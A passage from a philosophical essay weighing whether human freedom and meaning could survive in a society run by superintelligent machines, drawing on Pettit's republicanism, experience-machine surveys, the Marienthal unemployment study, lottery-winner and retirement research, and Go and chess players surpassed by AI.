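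A right to leave works differently, by making people less dependent. Pettit counts the right to divorce among the legal protections against domination, because a wife who can leave is less in her husband's power. The right of exit that Banks gave the Culture's citizens could protect people in the same way if they had somewhere to go that the machines couldn't reach. If the machines could follow them anywhere, people could leave only as long as the machines allowed it. Few people would use the right, either, if leaving meant giving up the medicine that kept them alive.

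A built-in limit is the most promising of these remedies, and Sparrow himself accepts that a strong enough limit would preserve freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Pettit's example of Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at twenty-four hours' notice. Bob can refuse her tonight without dominating her, because he is following her instructions and she can have the keys tomorrow. People could likewise have a machine hold them to rules they had chosen, provided they could change the rules after a delay. If they could never change the rules, the machine would be their master, and their grandchildren would live under a master they hadn't chosen.

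The limit would have to restrict what the machine can do as well as what it usually does. Tegmark's gatekeeper has only one job, but a machine powerful enough to do that job could probably do many other things.

Rost thinks institutional design alone cannot solve the problem. People can reform a human institution that dominates them or replace its officials, but with a superintelligence, the gap in ability is itself the source of the domination. Rost doubts that Pettit's theory, which assumes that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, can simply be extended to this case. Transhumanists could try to narrow the gap by enhancing people until they could judge and contest what the machine did. But if only some people were enhanced, they could dominate everyone else.

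### Separating freedom from meaning

People can lack freedom without being useless, and they can be useless without lacking freedom.

| Case | Example | Does the freedom objection apply? | Does the meaning objection apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominated and needed | An enslaved doctor with a kind owner, whose patients would die without her | Yes | No |
| Dominated and not needed | A well-fed resident of a machine-run society whose rulers could overrule her in anything | Yes | Yes |
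| Free and needed | A village doctor in a well-run democracy | No | No |
| Free and not needed | A citizen with an equal share in government, where tools that can't act by themselves do all the useful work | No | Yes, or very nearly |

The enslaved doctor's work may give her life a great deal of meaning, and that does nothing to excuse her owner.

A citizen whom nobody needs, and whose tools are machines, is free only if she and her fellow citizens control whoever controls those tools. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will of their own. But Sparks and Jayaram agree that an algorithm can transmit the will of its makers, and Hamilton argues that the algorithms behind advertising and social media already give companies power over users who can't hold those companies to account.

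A superintelligence would probably have enough of a will to count as dominating people, even if it felt nothing. Pettit counts companies, which have no feelings, among the agents that can dominate.

Citizens also have something useful left to do. Pettit writes that laws can't keep people free unless people are brave enough to assert their rights and cooperative enough to share in controlling their government. So a free society always needs some effort from its citizens, though in a large country it needs very little from any one of them.

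Civic humanists such as Hannah Arendt value active citizenship as part of a good human life, while Pettit and his allies value it as a means of staying free. Many people still confuse the two views, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Transhumanists who want people to shape their own future resemble the civic humanists if they think the shaping gives life its meaning, and Pettit if their objection is to having a master.

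The two objections also differ in whether changing what people want could answer them. If a subjective account of meaning is right, a treatment that made idle people love gardening above everything else could restore meaning to their lives, but it couldn't make them free. Berlin pointed out that a prisoner doesn't become free by learning to enjoy prison, and Pettit agrees. So the contentment of Huxley's workers doesn't answer the freedom objection.

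Someone who accepts only the meaning objection could live under a master that left important work to people. She would have little objection to Tegmark's protector god if it only deflected asteroids. She would be less happy in a free country where tools did all the useful work.

Someone who accepts only the freedom objection would make the opposite choice. She could enjoy a life of games and long lunches as long as nobody had unchecked power over her, but she would object to the superintelligence that watched for asteroids, because it could do more whenever it liked. She also has no reason to prefer human rulers as such, because a few people with unchecked command of the machines would be masters too. She therefore needs the stronger feasibility premise that people in general, not just some of them, can share control of the machines.

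## Experiments on control, effort and reality

Nursing-home residents live a little as people would in a machine-run society. The staff cook, clean, organise the entertainment and make most of the decisions, and nobody needs the residents to do anything. Max More warned that people become passive when they expect progress as a gift from a superior force, and many residents are passive. But they are also old and often ill, so we can't tell just by watching them whether the care made them passive.

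### Choices and a plant

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested whether more choice and responsibility would help nursing home residents in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They suspected that residents were in poor condition partly because they lived in "a virtually decision-free environment", and that the damage was reversible.

According to the World Database of Happiness's *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the researchers picked two floors with similar residents in a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut, and randomly assigned a treatment to each. On the fourth floor, the home's administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves. They also got some choices to make and a plant to look after. On the second floor, she stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents, and the staff watered the plants. Both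 groups were treated kindly, but in different ways.

Langer and Rodin reported that the fourth-floor residents became more alert and active and felt better than the others. When they checked nurses' ratings, health and deaths eighteen months later, the benefits seemed to have lasted.

The result about deaths is the most famous and the least secure. The researchers later corrected one of their calculations in an erratum, writing that the outcome was "only marginally significant" and calling for a more cautious reading. The care industry trade publication McKnight's quotes the erratum in *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* The psychologist James Coyne, who says he has done some similar research, pointed out that other scholars had cited the study 848 times and the erratum six times.

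The sample was also small. The Skeptic's *Hotels and houseplants* puts the number of residents at 91, while the World Database of Happiness lists 45 respondents and a non-response of 51 per cent, so the researchers seem to have had full data on only about half. A larger problem is that the researchers gave each treatment to one whole floor. A livelier nurse on the fourth floor that year, or a bad winter of flu on the second, could have produced the same results. Choosing the floors at random does little to rule out such differences when there are only two floors.

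Attempts to repeat the work haven't settled the matter. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* followed a similar plan with 14 residents in each group. The residents who got the message about responsibility and real opportunities to exercise control noticed the difference, but groups of 14 can reliably reveal only very large effects on other outcomes. A failed 2011 replication mentioned in The Skeptic was of a different Langer study, on hotel room attendants.

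Even if the benefits were real, their cause is unclear, because Langer and Rodin gave the fourth floor choices, plants to care for and an encouraging speech all at once. Making choices about her day lets a resident direct her own life. Watering a plant is closer to what the meaning premise describes, because the plant would die without her care. A machine-run society could easily offer people such choices, and it could also leave the care of plants to them.

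### When control is taken back

In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Richard Schulz, students visited people in a retirement home. One group of residents decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted. A second group had no say but knew in advance when the student would come, a third got visits without warning, and a fourth got none. The first two groups did about equally well, and both did better than the other two.

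This makes it harder to use the nursing-home studies to argue for human control. Perhaps people benefit from being able to plan, and control is only one way to make planning possible. A machine that kept to stable, simple rules, as Yudkowsky recommended, could make people's lives predictable without giving them any say in the rules.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa later followed up the same residents. The two groups that had gained from the visits declined sharply after the students stopped coming, while the other two stayed roughly as they were. One of those stable groups, which had received unannounced visits, had also lost its visitors, so the loss of company can't easily explain the difference. Schulz's groups were small, so these results call for caution, but they suggest that losing control may be worse than never having had it. If so, the first generation to hand its affairs to machines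 might suffer much more than its grandchildren, who would have nothing to compare their lives with.

### The experience machine and its variations

In 1974, Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. Someone connected to it would float in a tank while it stimulated her brain, and she would think she was writing a great novel or making a friend. She would not remember plugging in. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in because they want to do things and not just experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with reality.

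Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to argue against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. The thought experiment also bears on Yudkowsky's claim that people want to steer their lives and not just believe that they do, because a person inside the machine would falsely believe they were steering.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's question to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students in New Zealand, and 66 chose reality. But they may have refused the machine because they preferred the life they already had, whether or not it was real. Felipe De Brigard therefore reversed the story, telling students that their lives so far had been a computer program and asking whether they wanted to unplug. According to The Chronicle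 of Higher Education, he told some students nothing about their real lives, some that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and some that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

Reversing the story makes the machine the familiar option, so the bias may now favour the machine instead. Weijers tried to remove the bias with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Boris has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine, and must now settle in one or the other for good. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

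Two other studies changed what people would gain or lose. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with a pill that would give pleasure without changing how people perceived the world. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of conference slides, Weijers (2018) asked some people to imagine that their family and friends had all plugged into their own machines.

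| Study | What people had to decide | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, students | Whether to plug in, in Nozick's version | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Whether to plug in, in a shorter version | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Whether to take the pill | 53% |
| De Brigard | Whether to stay plugged in, knowing nothing of real life | 46% |
| De Brigard | Whether to stay, if real life is a prison | 87% |
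| De Brigard | Whether to stay, if real life is wealth in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, students | Whether Boris should choose the machine, where he was happier | 55% |
| Rowland | Whether Boris should choose the machine, if equally happy | 10% |
| Weijers, online workers | Whether to plug in | 42% |
| Weijers, online workers | Whether to plug in, if family and friends already have | 68% |

De Brigard asked only 24 students about each version, so his 54 per cent for reality in the first version is 13 people. The other groups were larger but still modest, with 77 students for Weijers's version of Boris, 81 people for Rowland's, and 140 and 101 for the two versions with online workers. Three of the rows show answers to more or less Nozick's own question, and between 16 and 42 per cent of people said yes. Because the results vary this much with wording and sample, no single figure is strong evidence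 on its own.

### How much is attachment to the familiar

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) gives the example of students who were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. They could swap for free, but only about 10 per cent did. If the students had based their choice only on which item they liked better, about half should have swapped.

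De Brigard thinks the same bias explains the answers about the machine, because people want to keep the life they have whether or not it is real. His best evidence is that half of the students offered a real life of wealth in Monaco turned it down. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), he adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

Weijers's results suggest that status quo bias accounts for part of the answers. He changed Nozick's story in three steps. Tidying up distracting details raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and giving the stranger a life already split between machine and reality added another 12. Only the last change directly addresses the bias, though the second may also reduce it, since people may be less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own. The distracting details matter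 because many people don't accept the story's terms. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that the story rules out, such as a worry that the machine might break down.

In a 2020 survey reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 77 per cent of 1,642 philosophers said they would not enter the experience machine, and 13 per cent said they would. But Guido Löhr found in 2018 that 46 per cent of philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the scenario in some way, compared with 39 per cent of other people.

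It can also be rational to prefer the life one has. A student who unplugs and goes to Monaco will never see her friends again, and she might reasonably mind that even if they were never real. Among the online workers, the share who would join a machine rose by 26 percentage points when the scenario had their family and friends already in machines, though they would meet only simulated versions of them. So quite a few of those who refuse the machine seem to do so more for the people they love than for reality itself. That reason wouldn't apply to a machine-run society, where those people would still be there.

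Weijers also found that people who had felt depressed in the past week were more willing to plug in. He warned that he had tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, which makes chance findings likely.

Status quo bias may also explain a little of the preference for human control. In 2006, Bostrom and Ord proposed a "reversal test", in which people who oppose a change consider whether they would also oppose a change in the other direction. Someone who would refuse to move to the Culture could ask herself whether she would vote to switch off the Minds and let people run things if she had grown up there. The answers of De Brigard's students suggest that many people would leave the Minds on. Their choice would not count in favour of the Minds, because they would be just as attached to what they were used to.

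### Whether people value really steering

Rowland's result is the strongest evidence that people care about more than how life feels. When both lives were equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose the real one for Boris, and seven of the other eight either seem to have ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Rowland undermined the study by giving people no way to say that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had foreseen this objection and asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. If people had been indifferent, they would also have split about evenly between the two boxes.

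That reply seems good enough to me, but there is also the freebie problem. Suppose a woman is 95 per cent sure that reality doesn't matter. If the two lives are equally happy, she should still choose the real one, because she gives up no happiness and it might be better. So Rowland's 90 per cent is compatible with people caring only very slightly about reality.

An experiment can test how much people care about reality by making real life much worse than life in the machine. De Brigard's prison scenario did that, and 21 of 24 students chose to stay in the machine. Rowland takes this to suggest that many people value both pleasure and reality but put more weight on pleasure. The same pattern would count against the weight premise. Prison is an extreme case, but so are many of the illnesses and hardships that a machine-run society would end.

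None of these studies tests the desire for control by itself. A person in the tank lacks real surroundings, real company and real influence, and someone who refuses it might be objecting to the loss of any of the three. Residents of a machine-run society would lack only real influence. The pill scenario comes a little closer to separating these objections, since someone who takes the pill can still act in the real world, and the pill was much more popular than the tank. But it is also less outlandish, which may be why more people accepted it.

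Nozick himself described a better case, which philosophers discuss far less. He imagined a "result machine" that would produce in the world any result its user would have produced. The user would get a real novel or a real cure without having written or discovered it. He found such machines disturbing because they would live our lives for us, which is nearly the same as the complaint against the Minds.

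An experiment could use a case like Yudkowsky's and ask people to choose between two lives. In one, a woman works for years to save her town's theatre, and it survives because of her. In the other, she does the same work and has the same satisfaction, but a machine would have saved the theatre anyway. To avoid the freebie problem, the experimenter would have to make the first life less comfortable and see how much comfort people would give up for it. Supporters of human control would have some evidence for the weight premise if most people would accept a bad back to have really saved the theatre, and critics would have some evidence against it if most people would hardly accept a cold.

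### Effort that feels meaningful

People usually avoid effort when they can get the same reward without it, yet they run marathons and do hard crosswords. The psychologists Michael Inzlicht and Aidan Campbell argued in "Effort Feels Meaningful" (2022) that effort can give people a sense of purpose even when they dislike it. In later experiments, Campbell, Inzlicht and a colleague found that people tended to judge tasks more meaningful when the tasks took more effort.

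This fits Bradford's view that difficult activity is good in itself. It is also encouraging for Danaher's game-players, because the effort doesn't need to be useful to anyone. But people may also be justifying themselves, since someone who has just spent an hour on a tedious puzzle has a reason to tell herself it was worth something.

People seem to find effort less appealing when they can see it come to nothing. Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec (2008) paid people to build Lego figures, paying less for each new one. Some participants' finished figures stayed on the desk. For others, the experimenter took each figure apart while they were building the next, then handed them the same pieces again. The second group stopped sooner, although the work and the pay were the same.

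People care whether their work leaves something behind, at least when someone undoes it in front of them. But nobody needed the Lego figures left on the desk either, so apparently a result can be useless and still keep people going. If the man whose harbour a Mind secretly runs found out, he would be more like the participants who watched their figures being taken apart.

### Working with AI and then without it

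Researchers can now use generative AI to study a mild version of the machine-run society, in which a machine does the harder part of a task and a person tidies up. Wu, Liu, Ruan and colleagues published online experiments on this in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Participants did ordinary office tasks such as writing an email or coming up with ideas. Some had a chatbot's help with the first task, then did a different one alone, while others worked alone throughout.

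People did better work with the chatbot, but the improvement didn't carry over to the task they did alone. After switching to solo work, they felt more in control, but they were also more bored and less interested in the work.

Participants regained control when they went back to writing emails themselves, but they also became bored, which suggests that control isn't what makes work absorbing. One explanation is that writing an email from scratch is duller after a machine has written one for you. Another is that the participants had no stake in these emails, so they had little reason to value being in charge of them. The results don't show that working with AI makes life feel less meaningful, because the researchers measured interest and boredom over a single short session. They do give some support to Yudkowsky's fear that reliable help takes away people's wish to try for themselves.

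Help can also leave people less able to do a task themselves. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) let high-school students in Turkey practise mathematics with AI. Some used an ordinary chatbot that would give them answers, and others used a version, designed with teachers' help, that gave hints. Both groups solved more practice problems than students without AI. In a later exam without help, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI, while the hints did little or no harm.

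The chatbot that gives hints is like the helper in Yudkowsky's theatre example who teaches the woman to raise money, while the ordinary chatbot is like the helper who just secures the theatre. This evidence is more relevant to the feasibility premise than to meaning. People who want to be able to take decisions back from machines will have to keep practising them, and the students did not realise how much they were forgetting until the exam.

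### People who have never needed to try

Like everyone who has judged the Culture, the participants in all these experiments grew up in a world that rewards effort. That may partly explain why effort feels meaningful to them and why the fourth-floor residents became livelier when they had something to do. A child who had never seen anyone work for a living might not respond this way, or might respond just as strongly. Researchers can't test this by randomly assigning children to grow up in plenty. Langer and Rodin's study was long for an experiment, but it measured the benefits over only eighteen months of the residents' lives.

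The experiments also measure only feelings and choices, which could settle whether a life has meaning only if a subjective account is right.

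## People freed from need, and what people say they want

In the 1890s, the psychologist William James planned to spend a day at the summer assembly on Chautauqua Lake, in New York State, but stayed for a week. Thousands of people went there for lectures, sport, religious services and concerts with a chorus of seven hundred. The community had no poverty, drunkenness, crime or police, and James (1899), in *Talks To Teachers On Psychology*, calls it a "middle-class paradise".

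When William James left Chautauqua, he was surprised to feel relieved. He caught himself longing for something "primordial and savage", even something as bad as an Armenian massacre, to set the balance straight. He decided that the place lacked danger and strain. People there were enjoying what earlier generations had fought for, and had nothing left to fight for themselves.

Many readers feel much the same about the Culture. But this is one man's reaction to a week's holiday, and he mainly missed having something to watch. He writes that our emotions seem to require "the sight of the struggle going on", which is different from wanting to struggle. The people in a massacre would not have felt that it set any balance straight.

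James soon had second thoughts. From the train to Buffalo, he saw a workman high on the edge of an iron building and realised that he had been a remote spectator of life, failing to notice the courage that miners, firemen and railway workers needed every day. For a while he agreed with Tolstoy, who thought that labourers understood the meaning of life better than educated people did. Then he read Walter Wyckoff, who had taken a job as an unskilled labourer and found that the men felt no pride in their work and longed only for the signal to stop. He concluded that hard work wasn't enough by itself, and neither were ideals, since a professor may have plenty of them and never risk anything for one.

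James concluded that a significant life combines an ideal with courage and endurance in pursuing it. He thought people would always have the chance to live such a life, however society changed. He also thought that many visitors to Chautauqua probably had hidden struggles.

James's conclusion is closer to the critics of the meaning objection than to its supporters. A woman in a machine-run society who spent ten painful years learning to write the music she thought worth writing would seem to meet his standard, whether or not anybody needed the music. But James also thought that a person's courage counts for more when it accomplishes something, and the workers who changed his mind were building bridges and running freight trains. He didn't consider a city that no longer needed such workers.

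Researchers have studied people who lost their jobs, came into money or retired. None of these people lived under machine rule, and most still lived among people whose work was needed. An Austrian village where almost everyone lost their jobs at once is a partial exception.

### A village without work

Marienthal, a village near Vienna, had grown up around a textile factory that closed in 1929. *Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) describes what happened to the village's 478 families. The researchers began their study in December 1931, when only about one family in five still had a member in regular work. They kept a file on every family, recorded 62 life histories, and asked 80 people to write down how they had spent a day. They also gave out clothes, provided free medical care and taught courses, partly to help and partly so that people would talk to them.

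People had far more free time but did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging and had recently acquired more books. Subscriptions to the main socialist newspaper fell by 60 per cent despite a discount for the unemployed, while a more entertaining paper from the same party lost only 27 per cent. The park grew wild because nobody looked after it. Neighbours still brought soup to each other's children, but they also denounced each other more often for working while on relief. The authorities received 9 denunciations in 1928–29 and 28 in 1930–31, and nearly all of the extra ones were unfounded.

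The men lost track of time. When the researchers watched the main street from a window, 39 of 68 men stopped at least three times on their way, compared with 3 of 32 women. A 33-year-old man accounted for one hour of his morning by writing "In the meantime midday comes around." Another hour was "empty". By contrast, an employed metalworker in Vienna read a newspaper, talked with his wife, spent time with his children and went to a political meeting, all on top of a full day at the factory.

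The women were busy all day with cooking, cleaning and mending, so Jahoda and colleagues call them "merely unpaid, not really unemployed". Their sense of time stayed intact. Yet many of them wanted to go back to the factory, even though working there had meant doing the housework late at night. One twenty-nine-year-old said the day she went back would be the happiest of her life. She said this was not only because of the money, but because she wasn't really alive when she was alone within her own four walls.

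These women's experience counts against the view that people mainly need to be needed. Their families depended on them more than ever, and they still missed the factory. They seem to have missed company and a wider life, which a machine-run society could offer without anyone's labour. The men are better evidence for the meaning objection, because they had lost most of their usefulness and didn't fill their time with anything else.

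The researchers estimated that 23 per cent of families were "unbroken", meaning they still had plans and energy. Another 70 per cent were "resigned", which meant they kept their homes in order but expected nothing from the future. The other 7 per cent were "broken", either in despair or no longer trying.

These percentages are less precise than they look. The team had studied only 100 families in detail, and had met them because they most urgently needed help. Sixteen were unbroken, 48 resigned and 36 broken. The researchers came to believe that these 36 were the only broken families among the village's 478, or about 7 per cent. They divided the remaining 93 per cent between unbroken and resigned in the same ratio as in their sample, one to three. Sixty people had also emigrated since 1930, probably including many of the most energetic, so the village may have looked more resigned than its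 people originally were.

Poverty could explain much of the resignation. Incomes had fallen to about a quarter of normal wages. Some children stayed away from school because they had no shoes, and owners no longer bothered to report missing dogs. Within the village, families with a little more money coped better. The unbroken families averaged about 34 schillings a month per adult, with each child counted as a fraction of an adult, while the broken ones had between 19 and 25.

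But poverty doesn't easily explain why people stopped borrowing free books. Worry might explain it, since one woman said she used to know most of the books in the library but now had other problems. People in a machine-run society would have neither her worries nor her hope that the factory might reopen, so it's hard to know whether they would read.

People also adapted to some extent. The theatre club staged four productions in 1929, when everyone thought they would starve, and ten in 1930. The wrestling club disbanded and started again a year later. Jahoda went back in late 1933 and still concluded that only work of some kind could counter the resignation. She supported a compulsory work scheme run by a government she strongly opposed.

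### Money without the loss of work

Lottery winners suddenly have more money and can keep their jobs if they like. Simply comparing rich and poor people can't show how money affects happiness, since cheerful people may earn more. Lotteries avoid this problem by handing out money at random.

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. They compared each winner of a large prize in a subscription lottery with people of the same age and sex who had held the same number of tickets and won nothing large. Other players had won a place on a television show where a further draw decided their prize, and the researchers compared those who drew large amounts with those who drew small ones. They published their analysis plan before seeing any answers, which stopped them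 from picking whichever result looked best. They received 3,362 responses, a rate of 69 per cent.

A prize of $100,000 after tax, about two years' income for a typical household in the sample, had the following effects. A standard deviation is a common measure of how much people's answers differ.

| Outcome | Effect of $100,000, in standard deviations | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | Yes |
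| Satisfaction with life overall | 0.037 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.016 | No |
| Mental health | 0.013 | No |

The effect on life satisfaction was small, about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. But it lasted, with no sign that winners got used to the money and returned to their earlier level of satisfaction. Most of the effect seems to have come from winners feeling better about their finances.

This mildly supports the critics of the meaning objection, since winners were still glad of the money many years later. There is no sign that the money left them bored or depressed, but they also weren't clearly happier. Supporters of human control can reply that life satisfaction isn't meaning, which the study didn't measure directly. Its closest measure was an index of mental health, which barely changed. SOFI's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, a summary from the Swedish institute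 where Lindqvist works, says the index included questions about "feelings of being important".

A more basic limit is that the study shows what happens when people become richer in a world that still needs them, whereas in a machine-run society they would also no longer be needed. Earlier research on the same lotteries found that winners cut back their work only modestly, spreading the reduction over many years, so most winners of working age still had colleagues and customers who relied on them. Their decision to keep working is some evidence that people want more from a job than money, although most prizes were also too small to retire on.

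### Retirement and purpose

Retired people are a closer comparison, because they usually stop work for good and still have an income. Psychologists have also asked them about purpose, which is closer to meaning than happiness is.

Many studies find that retired people feel less purpose than people who work. The review *Purpose in Life in Older Adults* cites a meta-analysis that found this pattern. In *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?*, Best and Hill (2020) found that among 558 people in Hawaii with an average age of 60, those who had fully retired reported less purpose than those still working, but those who had partly retired did not. Perhaps a little work is enough to maintain a sense of purpose.

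Retirement itself may not cause the lower sense of purpose, however. People often retire because they are ill or because their employer pushes them out, and either could lower their sense of purpose on its own. Someone who already feels her job is pointless may also retire sooner.

Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021), in *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, tried to get round this problem with data on 8,113 Americans from a nationally representative panel. They used the incentives in Social Security, the American state pension. People become much more likely to retire at the ages when the pension rules reward it, but reaching those ages otherwise has little effect on their sense of purpose. So if purpose changes at those ages, retirement is probably the reason. Economists call this an instrumental-variable analysis, and it works only if the pension rules affect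 purpose through retirement alone.

In the same data, retirement was correlated with lower purpose, as in the earlier research. But when Yemiscigil and colleagues used the pension incentives to estimate the effect of retirement itself, they found a sizable increase in purpose, mainly among people of lower socioeconomic status who had left dissatisfying jobs.

This result is the best evidence here against the claim that people need a job to feel their lives have a purpose. It applies most directly to people who retired because the pension rules encouraged them to, and might not hold for people who loved their work or lost it through illness. According to the review, the gain appeared in the early years of retirement, so it may partly be relief.

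What retired people do also seems to matter. Lewis and Hill (2020), in *Does Being Active Mean Being Purposeful in Older Adulthood?*, followed older Americans through three rounds of a survey between 2008 and 2016. People reported more purpose at times when they did more leisure activities. Comparing each person with herself helps to rule out that purposeful people are just more active by nature. But a bout of illness could reduce both her activities and her sense of purpose, and feeling purposeful may make someone more inclined to go out.

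Hill, Best and colleagues surveyed 2,009 American adults for *Older Adults Place Greater Importance Than Younger Adults on a Purposeful Retirement*, and the older ones thought a purpose in retirement was more important than the younger ones did. People approaching retirement apparently don't look forward to a life of mere ease. Some people may still stop minding whether they have a purpose, and the meaning objection would matter less to retired people if they didn't mind.

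### Why the results point in different directions

The unemployed of Marienthal became listless when they stopped working, while many American retirees found more purpose. The lottery winners mostly kept their jobs and became slightly more satisfied. These groups differed in several ways unrelated to whether anyone needed them.

| Group | Income | How work ended | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed in Marienthal | Fell to about a quarter of normal wages | The factory closed | Most families became resigned |
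| Swedish lottery winners | Rose | Most kept working | More satisfied with life, no clear change in happiness |
| American retirees who responded to pension incentives | A pension replaced some of their pay | They chose to stop, with some encouragement | More purpose, mainly after leaving bad jobs |

The most obvious difference is that the villagers lost their income. A machine-run society would provide plenty, so in this respect its people would be more like comfortable pensioners.

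Unemployment also carries a stigma, since most people think of a pensioner as someone who has earned a rest and of an unemployed man as someone who has failed. The stigma was milder in Marienthal than it might have been, because nearly everyone was in the same position, and the researchers found fewer extreme symptoms there than others had seen among German vagrants. But children in nearby villages wrote that they were glad their parents still had work, and one mother in Marienthal spent her days patching clothes so that her children wouldn't be ashamed. In a society where nobody worked, being without a job wouldn't make anyone different.

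People also cope better with a change they have chosen. Most of the retirees could have kept working, whereas one man in Marienthal applied for 130 jobs in a year and got no replies. A machine-run society is harder to classify, because the first generation might vote for it or have it forced on them, and their children would never have had the choice.

Finally, the effect of leaving work depends on the job. *Meaning making in retirement transition*, a study of retired people in Slovakia, finds that besides pay, a job can provide a routine, an identity, company and a sense of accomplishment. A tedious job under a bad manager may provide only the routine. The retirees who gained most had left jobs like that, while the women of Marienthal remembered the factory as the centre of their social life. Machines would take over both kinds of job, which could free some people from work they disliked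 but deprive others of company they valued.

So Marienthal is poor evidence that a life of plenty would be empty. The retirees are also weak evidence that it would be fulfilling, because they had working lives to look back on, unlike people born into plenty. A machine-run society might supply the income, company and routine that the villagers lost, but it would still have to find a substitute for the sense of accomplishment from work.

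The children of Marienthal also show why it is hard to judge people's lives by how content they are. The researchers calculated that the Christmas presents children asked for would cost an average of 12 schillings in Marienthal and 36 in the surrounding villages. The Marienthal children had learned to want less. If people in a machine-run society stopped wanting to shape their future, they might be content for the same reason.

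### Players who can no longer be the best

Chess and Go players already live with machines that play much better than they do. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players of his generation, by four games to one.

Lee retired in 2019, at thirty-six. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there would still be an entity he could not defeat. In a 2024 interview with *The New York Times*, he said that losing to AI had felt like his whole world collapsing and that he could no longer enjoy the game. He had learned Go as a kind of art, and he found that hard to believe in once a program could produce the best move.

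Lee's testimony is powerful, but other players reacted differently. Ke Jie, the Chinese champion, lost all three games to a stronger version of AlphaGo in 2017 but went on to win more world titles against people. Lee had also been in a dispute with South Korea's Go association for several years, so the machine may not have been his only reason for retiring.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a very strong program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, but it improved markedly once programs had surpassed people. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these tended to be good.

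Some of the improvement probably comes from memorising what the programs do. A player who repeats a machine's opening is a little like the assistant who placed AlphaGo's stones. But nobody can memorise a whole game of Go, because the opponent soon does something unexpected, so players must have learned something they could use themselves. The study measured the quality of play, not enjoyment or meaning, but it does count against the idea that people inevitably stop trying once a machine is better.

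Chess has become far more popular since computers became better at it than people. Chess.com, the largest online chess site, had more than 10 million members active on a single day in January 2023, and its total membership passed 200 million in 2025. The total overstates how many people play, because it includes abandoned and duplicate accounts. The pandemic, online streamers and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* all helped, so computers may not have caused the growth, but they clearly didn't prevent it.

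These figures make Danaher's hope for a life of games look more reasonable. They also fit Amodei's point that people enjoy things they will never be the best at. Lee had been at the top, which may be why he lost more.

The popularity of chess suggests that people can enjoy an activity after machines have surpassed them at it, but not that they would be satisfied if every activity were like chess. Nobody needed good chess moves even before 1997, when a computer beat the world champion, so machines took over no useful task. Chess players can also go to work and do something that others rely on. Unlike surgeons, they can exclude machines without harming anyone else.

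### Where people say they find meaning

If comfort made people's lives less meaningful, we might expect to see some sign of it in rich countries. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener's *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations* (2014) reports one. It uses the Gallup World Poll, which asked people in 132 countries whether they felt their lives had "an important purpose or meaning". People in poor countries were more likely to say yes, although people in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives.

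People in poor countries were more religious on average, which helped to explain their greater sense of meaning even after the researchers controlled for education, birth rates and how individualistic each country was. If religion is what matters, people in a machine-run society could still find meaning, since machines wouldn't stop them from praying. Prosperity might weaken religion, but it could do that under human control too.

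The study also compares different countries, not the same people before and after they became rich, and poor and rich countries differ in many ways besides wealth. Its yes-or-no question doesn't measure how strong a person's sense of purpose is. People in the rich countries also weren't redundant, since they had jobs and children and most of them were needed by somebody. So the study gives only slight support to the claim that plenty makes lives less meaningful, and hardly any to the claim that redundancy does.

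For *What Makes Life Meaningful?* (2021), the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 18,850 adults in 17 advanced economies what aspects of their lives they found "meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying". The samples were meant to represent each population. People answered in their own words, and researchers sorted the answers into topics. In the median country, 38 per cent mentioned their family, 25 per cent their work and 19 per cent their material well-being. In the United States 15 per cent mentioned religion, but no more than 5 per cent did anywhere else surveyed.

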